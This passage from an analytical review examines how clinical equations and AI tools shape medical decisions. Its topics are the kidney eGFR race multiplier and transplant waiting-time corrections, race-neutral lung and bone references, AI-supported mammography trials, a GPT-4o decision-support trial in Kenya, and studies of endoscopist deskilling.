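Her estimate without the multiplier would have to fall to 17.3 before she qualified. If her eGFR falls 3 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 11 months. If it falls only 1.5 points a year, the drop takes about 22 months, so the multiplier caused the longest delays for patients whose disease progressed slowly. A patient whose kidneys failed suddenly might lose almost no waiting time, because it would start accruing when she began dialysis, whatever her eGFR.

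The rule also accepted a measured filtration rate or a measured creatinine clearance, for which the patient collects urine, usually over 24 hours. A doctor who suspected that 20.9 was too high could have ordered either test. But a doctor who trusted the printed number had no reason to, and a patient could lose a year of waiting time without anyone making a decision about it.

#### Sixty-four patients whom nobody referred

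Ahmed, Nutt and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Potential Impact of Race Multiplier Utilization*, searched medical records for Black patients whose kidney disease would be classified differently without the race multiplier. I.M. Matters (2020), a publication for American internists, reports that removing the multiplier would have moved 743 of 2,225 Black patients with kidney disease (33.4%) to a more severe stage. It would also have lowered the estimated kidney function (eGFR) of 64 patients from above 20 to 20 or below. None of these 64 had been referred, evaluated or listed for a transplant, compared with 30 (19.2%) of the 156 patients who were at or below 20 even with the multiplier.

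At the rate seen among the 156 patients, about 12 of the 64 would have been in the transplant system, so chance can't explain why none were. But the comparison is unfair because many of the 156 had much worse kidney function and stronger reasons for referral. A closer comparison would be with white patients whose kidney function estimates were also between 17.3 and 20.

Even that comparison would not distinguish deference from compliance. A doctor may have delayed a referral because she believed her patient's kidneys were too healthy for one, or she may have thought the multiplier was nonsense but delayed because an early referral would not have earned the patient any waiting time.

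### The 2021 equation and two changes in transplant policy

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers did not just delete the multiplier. They fitted the equation again to data from Black and other participants together, so its results lie between the two that laboratories used to print. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL gets the following estimates:

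| Equation | eGFR | Low enough to gain waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if recorded as Black | 21.5 | No |
| 2009, if not | 18.6 | Yes |
| 2021, for everyone | 19.7 | Yes |

A Black man with this creatinine level now qualifies. A man of the same age who isn't Black still qualifies, but his estimate is about one point higher than under the old equation, so it would have fallen to 20 a little later.

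American laboratories adopted the new kidney function equation quickly. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which opposes the change, reports that 30% of them were using it by March 2022, and that by late October it accounted for 70% of recent results in a database covering 167 million patients.

OPTN banned race-based equations from its own rules on 27 July 2022. The ban helped patients whose eGFR had yet to fall to 20, but it did not restore the waiting time that Black candidates had already lost. OPTN's board therefore approved a correction in December 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Reports often misdate the correction. Mass General Brigham's press release *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* puts the announcement in December 2023, and the abstract of *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*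 (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) gives July 2022. Researchers need the right date to compare transplants before and after the correction.

OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out what every kidney transplant program had to do by 3 January 2024. Staff had to notify all their candidates, review Black candidates' records, submit a waiting time correction for each candidate who qualified, and attest that they had finished. Each correction required a past test on which the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race multiplier but would have been 20 or below without it. OPTN could refer programs that did not complete these steps to its standards committee.

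### More transplants for Black candidates

In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the correction in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before a policy and another to the months after, and estimates the jump between them. HCPLive reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years.

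When the correction took effect, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among all other candidates did not jump significantly, and it fell just as fast afterwards.

In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the levelling off to the end of a one-time restoration of waiting time. That may be part of the explanation, but the decline was equally steep among people who had no waiting time restored, so it probably had some other cause. Black candidates also kept their gain relative to other candidates.

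#### Who gave up kidneys

Moving one candidate up a waiting list moves another down unless more kidneys become available. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes a commentary in which Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the study, says that the correction did not harm people of other races.

The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for 56,344 Black candidates would have lowered the rate for the 124,970 others by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. News reports give the change for the others as 0.6, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.7. That interval is centred on about −0.6, so the reports have probably dropped a minus sign. The study therefore makes a loss of 2.4 unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The overall transplant rate was rising, which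 would have reduced any loss. If the old equation had placed the others too high in the queue, a small loss would not be a reason to oppose the correction.

#### Other changes in the same years

The correction came less than six months after the ban, and Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, warns repeatedly that the effects of the two policies overlap. Li's official figures also show why a before-and-after comparison needs people whom neither policy was meant to help:

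| Candidates | Chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of registering, before and after the ban | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% → 26.9% | 5.14 → 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% → 21.8% | 6.35 → 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% → 23.9% | 5.81 → 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% → 21.3% | 5.01 → 4.47 |

Black candidates' chance of a transplant rose by 3.2 percentage points, and so did that of Asian candidates, whose eGFR had never included the multiplier. Deaths fell in every group, with a larger proportional drop among Hispanic candidates than among Black candidates. A researcher who looked only at Black candidates would have attributed all of their improvement to the policy.

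Better comparisons still favour the correction. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, adjusted for candidates' diagnoses, time on dialysis and other characteristics. It found that the transplant rate rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races, and it found no apparent difference in deaths on the waiting list. There is therefore good evidence that the correction brought more Black patients a transplant, but not yet that fewer of them died.

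### The patients without old blood tests

Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, found that only 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*. The share varied between transplant centres.

Obayemi and colleagues studied one large centre in Chicago. OPTN's contractor had given the centre a list of 274 Black candidates to check. Staff obtained corrections for 109 of them. Another 61 had died, left the waiting list or already received a transplant. Staff could not find a qualifying blood test for the remaining 104.

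Some of those 104 may never have had a qualifying result, because only an estimate between about 17 and 20 counted. But others had probably had the right test at a clinic whose records the centre couldn't see, or had gone without tests while their kidneys failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports Khazanchi's suggestion that some patients learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Schold similarly points out that people with better access to care have more old results to find. OPTN could correct the multiplier's effect only where records showed it, so the patients whom doctors had seen least were the hardest to compensate.

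The corrections may also overstate what some patients lost. Lyden and colleagues explain that OPTN backdates waiting time to the day of the old blood test. A white patient with an eGFR of 19 accrues no waiting time until somebody registers her, which may be years later. A Black patient with the same delay can now get credit for all of it, although the multiplier caused only part of the delay. The median of 1.7 years is therefore the waiting time OPTN restored, which may differ from the time patients lost because of the multiplier.

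### Deference and compliance in the transplant figures

We can infer little about what doctors believed from the jump in transplants. OPTN changed a date in a national database, and the allocation rules turned that change into more transplants, so no kidney doctor had to change her mind about a patient. Transplant staff submitted corrections because OPTN required them to, and they did so slowly. Howell reports that after six months, 12 of 232 programs had attested that they were finished.

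Programs were less bound to use the race multiplier than to adopt the correction. OPTN's rule did not forbid race-free estimates before July 2022, and Obayemi and colleagues' centre had stopped using race-based ones in November 2021. Programs that kept the multiplier until the ban were following a medical convention they could have dropped. That looks more like deference, although nobody asked them why they kept it.

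Referrals before dialysis are better evidence about doctors, since a doctor has to refer a patient before the patient can join the list. Li reports that the share of new Black candidates who registered before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% in the two years before the ban to 28.6% in the two years after. Some doctors may have referred patients earlier because they saw a lower estimate of kidney function. Others may have judged their patients' kidney function as they always had, but known that an early referral would now give the patient credit for waiting time.

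Researchers could tell these doctors apart by using the staggered switch in laboratories. The two largest American laboratory companies changed equations in 2022, LabCorp in February and Quest in July. For the months in between, researchers could compare how doctors who used each company made decisions that no transplant rule governs, such as whether to record kidney disease or send a patient to a specialist. They should include white patients, whose results went up. If doctors stopped recording kidney disease in white patients whose results moved from 59 to 61, that would be strong evidence that they were following the number.

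### Whether the new equation is more accurate

*New creatinine- And cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, the paper that introduced the 2021 equation, reports these median errors in 4,050 people whose filtration researchers had measured:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier for Black participants | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
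| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The revision reversed the direction of the median error for Black patients without changing its size, and increased the median error for everyone else. These medians are for people with all levels of kidney function, so one can't subtract 3.6 from an eGFR near 20, where errors in points should be smaller.

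*Retaining Race* uses these data to make the strongest objection to the new equation. A given eGFR from the 2009 equation corresponded to about the same measured filtration rate in Black and other patients, but the same eGFR from the 2021 equation corresponds to a higher measured rate in Black patients. A single eGFR threshold therefore treats patients with equal kidney function differently, which was also the complaint against the multiplier.

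Defenders of the new equation first reply that overestimating kidney function has different consequences from underestimating it. An overestimate can delay a diagnosis or a transplant, which is especially dangerous for Black Americans because they develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans. An underestimate also does harm, including needless worry and drug doses that are too small, but a doctor can repeat the test or order a better one. The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does, as it does when a tuberculosis programme sets its threshold.

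The other reply is that race was never a sound variable for an equation. Staff and patients assign it inconsistently, it means different things in Paris and Chicago, and it stands in for muscle, diet and other influences that doctors could assess directly. These problems are a good reason to look for a better measurement, but they don't by themselves show that an equation without race is accurate.

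Kidney function estimates are more accurate when they use cystatin C as well as creatinine. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, found that equations using both substances gave results that were on average 1.8 points too high in both Black participants and others, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, measured filtration in 1,167 English adults with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation came within 30% of the measured rate for 88.0% of them, the 2009 one for 90.2%, and equations with both substances for 94.9%.

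Lamb and colleagues also found signs that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white participants, while removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black participants. They call this evidence provisional because the study had only 60 Black participants. Cystatin C has problems too. A test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine, and one manufacturer's version gave such high readings that the researchers had to recalibrate it. An ordinary clinic could not have recalibrated the test, and its doctors would have had no way to notice that the readings were too high.

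Official bodies have drawn different conclusions. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, dropped the adjustment for Black patients in 2021 and asked for more research. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in people with diabetes, the European federation of laboratory medicine kept the 2009 equation without its adjustment for Black patients. The same blood test result may therefore give a Black patient a different eGFR in Berlin than in Chicago.

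#### Millions of changed labels

Small differences between equations reclassify many people. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deleting the multiplier would put 981,038 more Black adults below 60, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. The 2021 equation reclassifies fewer Black adults, because its results fall between the old ones. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a projection that it would put 584,000 Black adults in a more advanced stage. *Retaining Race* cites a projection that 5.51 million adults who aren't Black would lose the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease.

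None of these projections shows which labels are right, because the people in them did not have their filtration measured. The projections also assume that doctors would diagnose from a single test result, although KDIGO's guideline recommends a second test at least three months later.

### Lung function

A patient who takes a lung function test blows as hard and as long as she can into a machine called a spirometer. The total volume she blows out is her forced vital capacity. Tall people have bigger lungs than short people, and young adults bigger than old ones, so the volume means little until software compares it with a reference equation. It reports the comparison as a z-score:

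z = (measured volume − predicted volume) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much healthy people of the same height, age and sex differ from one another. Laboratories usually call a z-score below −1.645 abnormal, because only 5% of healthy people score lower.

The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 gave different predictions for white, African American and two groups of Asian patients. In 2022 the initiative produced a single set for everyone, and the American Thoracic Society recommended it the following year. The two patients below show what such a change does. Their volumes are invented, and the standard deviation is half a litre throughout:

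| | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volume | 3.00 litres | 3.20 litres |
| Predicted by the equation for her group | 3.50 (z = −1.0, normal) | 4.10 (z = −1.8, low) |
| Predicted by the single equation | 3.85 (z = −1.7, low) | 3.85 (z = −1.3, normal) |

The two women have swapped categories, although their lungs have not changed. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) found the same shift in patients at an American health system. With the new equations, the share of Black patients whose results suggested restricted lungs rose from about 27% to 38%, while the share of white patients fell from about 23% to 18%.

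*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) projected that the new equations would move about 12.5 million people in the United States into or out of a category of impaired breathing. Disability payments could rise by more than a billion dollars a year for Black veterans and fall by about half a billion for white veterans. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well, so there was little reason to prefer either based on patients' outcomes.

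It is harder to say who gains from this change than from the change in kidney equations. A lower z-score may lead a doctor to look for a disease she would have missed, and may entitle a miner to compensation. It may also disqualify him from a job that requires healthy lungs, or lead a surgeon to judge him too frail for an operation to remove a cancer. The surgeon can discount the score in light of other evidence, such as how far the patient can walk, but an official who applies a disability table usually has to use it even if she doubts it. Neither study observed what surgeons or officials did, so the projections assume that they would all follow the new result.

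### Bone density

A bone density scanner uses X-rays to measure the mineral in a patient's hip or spine, in grams per square centimetre. Here doctors use two comparisons. A Z-score compares the patient with people of her own age. A T-score compares her with healthy young adults:

T = (patient's density − average of young adults) ÷ their standard deviation

Under WHO's definition, a T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis, and one between −1 and −2.5 means low bone mass. Most 80-year-olds have less dense bones than most 25-year-olds, so an older woman can have a normal Z-score and still have osteoporosis.

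A T-score depends on which young adults supply the average. Scanner manufacturers at first used their own databases, which disagreed. Faulkner, Roberts and McClung (1996), in *Discrepancies in normative data between Lunar and Hologic DXA systems*, found that two leading makes of scanner gave the same women systematically different T-scores at the neck of the thigh bone, because their software compared the women with different groups of young adults. Specialists then adopted a common reference for the hip from NHANES III, a US government survey that had scanned a sample of the whole population.

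Suppose a woman's hip measures 0.63. These reference values are illustrative:

| | Manufacturer's database | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average of young women | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Her T-score | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| Category | Osteoporosis | Low bone mass |
| Density needed for osteoporosis | 0.65 or less | 0.56 or less |

After the software update, every woman with a bone density between 0.56 and 0.65 loses her osteoporosis diagnosis, although her risk of breaking a hip hasn't changed. This happens partly because the young women in the survey have a lower average density and partly because their densities vary more. The survey describes young American women better, but that doesn't make a T-score of −2.5 the right threshold for starting treatment.

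A doctor can't easily detect such a change from the report. She receives a T-score, often on a chart with coloured bands, and would need to look up the reference group to recalculate it. If she stops considering treatment because the point has moved out of the red band, she is deferring to the new reference. If the patient is 80 and has already broken a hip, the doctor has good reason to keep considering treatment, since age and earlier fractures raise fracture risk at any bone density. But if an insurer pays for a drug only at a T-score of −2.5 or below, the doctor may have to withhold it from a woman she still believes is at risk.

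## Screening and clinic studies: patient outcomes and clinicians' unaided skill

Medicare payments helped spread computer-aided detection (CAD), the first software that read mammograms. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. By 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying clinics extra to use it, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Clinics earned the fee whether or not the software changed a diagnosis, so its wide use is little evidence of how much radiologists trusted it and doesn't show that it helped patients. Researchers had to follow the women who had been screened to find out whether it did.

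Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

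*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) tested later CAD software on digital mammograms, when radiologists may have had more time to get used to the marks. The study covered 271 radiologists and 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Among radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. Omission errors could explain this result, if radiologists searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing. But the women were not randomly assigned, and a radiologist who used CAD at only one of her workplaces may have seen different patients there.

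### The Swedish trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, an AI program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

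This cut the number of readings by 44%. Removing the second reading for every woman would have cut it by 50%, so roughly one woman in nine must still have had two readings.

The obvious danger was that a lone radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, looked for these by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Sánchez gives the results from the trial's publications:

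| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target of showing that AI was not appreciably worse, but did not show that it was better. The ASCO Post's title, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, overstates the interval-cancer result. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, based on 75 cancers in one group and 89 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

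The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise even if AI prevents no interval cancers, because it is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had raised detection at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 and left interval cancers unchanged, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, whether or not finding them benefited the women.

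AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and 0.21 fewer appeared later, or about one fewer for every seven extra found. The other six might have been found at the next screening, so the women gained time, or they might never have caused symptoms, so the women were treated unnecessarily because of overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favors the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow too slowly to matter, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

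#### Bias and benefit in the same readers

MASAI's results may seem to contradict the experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues, in which AI errors misled radiologists. But those experimenters deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. In a screening programme a good program marks most cancers, so readers can lose heavily on the others and still find more in total. These figures are invented, apart from totals chosen to resemble MASAI's:

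| Of 100 women with breast cancer | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 whose cancer the AI marks | 66 | 77 |
| 15 whose cancer the AI does not mark | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 81 |

Here the readers miss half of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone, which is serious automation bias, yet seven more women have their cancer found. MASAI measured only the equivalent of the bottom row, so its results don't show how often its radiologists deferred or whether a different display would have prevented misses like the four in the middle row.

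Women with hard-to-see cancers are most at risk when the program's score determines how many readers check a mammogram. On stored mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have checked the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers but did no better on the interval cancers.

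### The German programme

MASAI tested one AI program in one national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer.

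The viewer tagged more than half of examinations as "normal". For a small number of highly suspicious ones, it used a feature its makers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without any marks. If she judged them clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the viewer and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

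That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists checked the worklist, read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more healthy women in the AI group and made AI look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Their checks support the method, but randomisation would have made it unnecessary.

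PRAIM is also unusually informative about deference because it recorded what radiologists did with the alerts. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have noticed some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating slightly when they say the cancers would otherwise have been missed. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

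The "normal" tag carried the opposite risk. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They overruled the tag on 8,032 examinations, which they sent to a group discussion. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls.

The software also classified the control group's examinations, but radiologists read these without the viewer that displayed its results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 women it classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists who used the viewer found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. Omission errors could explain the gap, but so could chance or differences between the women, because the figures are unadjusted and the radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women. Even if the viewer did lead radiologists to miss cancers,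 the loss would be one per 10,000 women classed as normal, compared with an estimated gain of one per 1,000 women screened.

It is unclear whether the extra detection helped the women. Of the roughly one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no figures for interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), which take two or three years of follow-up to count.

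### Why the newer results are better

The American and European studies differed in much more than the age of the software:

| | American CAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of readers | One | Two | Two |
| What the software did | Marked suspicious spots | Decided whether one or two radiologists read, and supported them | Tagged normal examinations and questioned some "clear" readings |
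| How researchers formed the groups | Clinics' and radiologists' own practice | Random assignment | Radiologists' choice, with adjustment |
| Follow-up for missed cancers | One year | Two years | Not yet reported |

Early CAD programs looked for features specified by engineers, such as specks of calcium, and most of their marks fell on harmless tissue. Newer programs are neural networks, and PRAIM's developers used more than two million images to train and test theirs. When a program makes fewer false marks, radiologists have fewer to dismiss and more reason to take each mark seriously.

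The workflow may matter as much. American radiologists had to judge marks on mammogram after mammogram. PRAIM's alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations in the AI group, and only after the radiologist had made an initial assessment. Eisemann and colleagues think this limits automation bias. But in Pesapane's small experiment, making an assessment first barely protected radiologists from wrong grades, so the rarity of the alerts could matter more than their timing.

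No study has tested the old software in the new workflow, or the new software in the old workflow, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Conclusions also depend on which outcomes are measured. CAD would have looked mildly promising if Fenton and colleagues had reported only sensitivity. MASAI is more convincing than PRAIM mainly because its researchers randomised the women and followed them long enough to count interval cancers.

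### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

Primary care clinicians must consider many more possible conditions than a radiologist reading a mammogram, and a correct diagnosis helps the patient only if the right treatment follows. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o at 16 Kenyan clinics run by a company called Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have GPT-4o check their electronic notes as they worked and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

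In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with detecting a child's condition that she says she would have missed on any other day. She referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits across the whole trial. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

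The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the unadjusted figures partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is fairer, but the reversal is a reason for some caution.

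Diagnoses can improve without a visible drop in treatment failures. About 98% of patients did well without AI, often because they had infections that clear on their own, so there were few failures to prevent. Fourteen days is also too short for most of the harm from missed high blood pressure or diabetes to appear. Njeri's patient may need surgery, and the benefit to him could take months or years to show.

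The trial was also too small to reliably detect the effect it seems to have found. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 would take about 10,800 patients in each group, even if patients' results were independent of one another, and this trial had about 4,700. A modest benefit therefore remains quite possible.

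A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The model checked what officers had written, so an officer could pass its checks by writing more. Fuller notes may also make the same diagnosis look better to an expert who never met the patient. This explanation fits some of the other results, in which officers with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children.

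The officers also did not follow the model closely. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which it had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of those decisions were presumably failures to act on good advice, and too little deference probably harmed these patients more than too much did.

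A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but officers might still not follow it, and two weeks would still be too short to see whether it prevented strokes.

### Evidence of deskilling in Poland

Diagnostic software that helps patients while it is in use could still harm them if clinicians become worse at working without it. Researchers were able to look for this effect at four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced polyp-detection software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the same endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

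*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

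Other explanations are more plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of examination times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, though more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

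The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give the best reason to doubt that lost skill explains the decline in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so one would expect a figure well above 28.4% if the patients and the pace of work had stayed the same. Something other than lost skill probably lowered detection both with and without AI, although endoscopists who had come to rely on the software might also have searched less carefully while it was running.

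Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in many randomised trials, endoscopists who used AI on some patients did worse than usual on the others. If so, the eight-point benefit overstates how much AI helps. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group of endoscopists who never use AI.

Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and focused. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any drop in detection seems to have involved less dangerous growths.

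### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
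|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had AI. Once they no longer had it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they first used it.

This study is larger than the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp afterwards ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than at the start, without adjustment for differences between patients. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. The evidence on the inexperienced group is weaker still, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

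Changes in the patients and the endoscopists could also have hidden a loss of skill. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps more likely. The before-and-after figures are not adjusted for these changes or for the experience the endoscopists gained. These endoscopists reached the last phase on average about 17 months after the first, and a trainee would normally improve in that time. If AI had slowed that improvement, the figures before and after AI might look the same.

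The results also depend on which polyps a study counts. In an Italian trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped detect adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If endoscopists stopped looking hard for the smallest growths, the Polish measure, which counts adenomas of any size, would fall, but the Norwegian one might not. The Norwegian measure may be closer to what matters for patients, though, because larger polyps are more likely to become dangerous.

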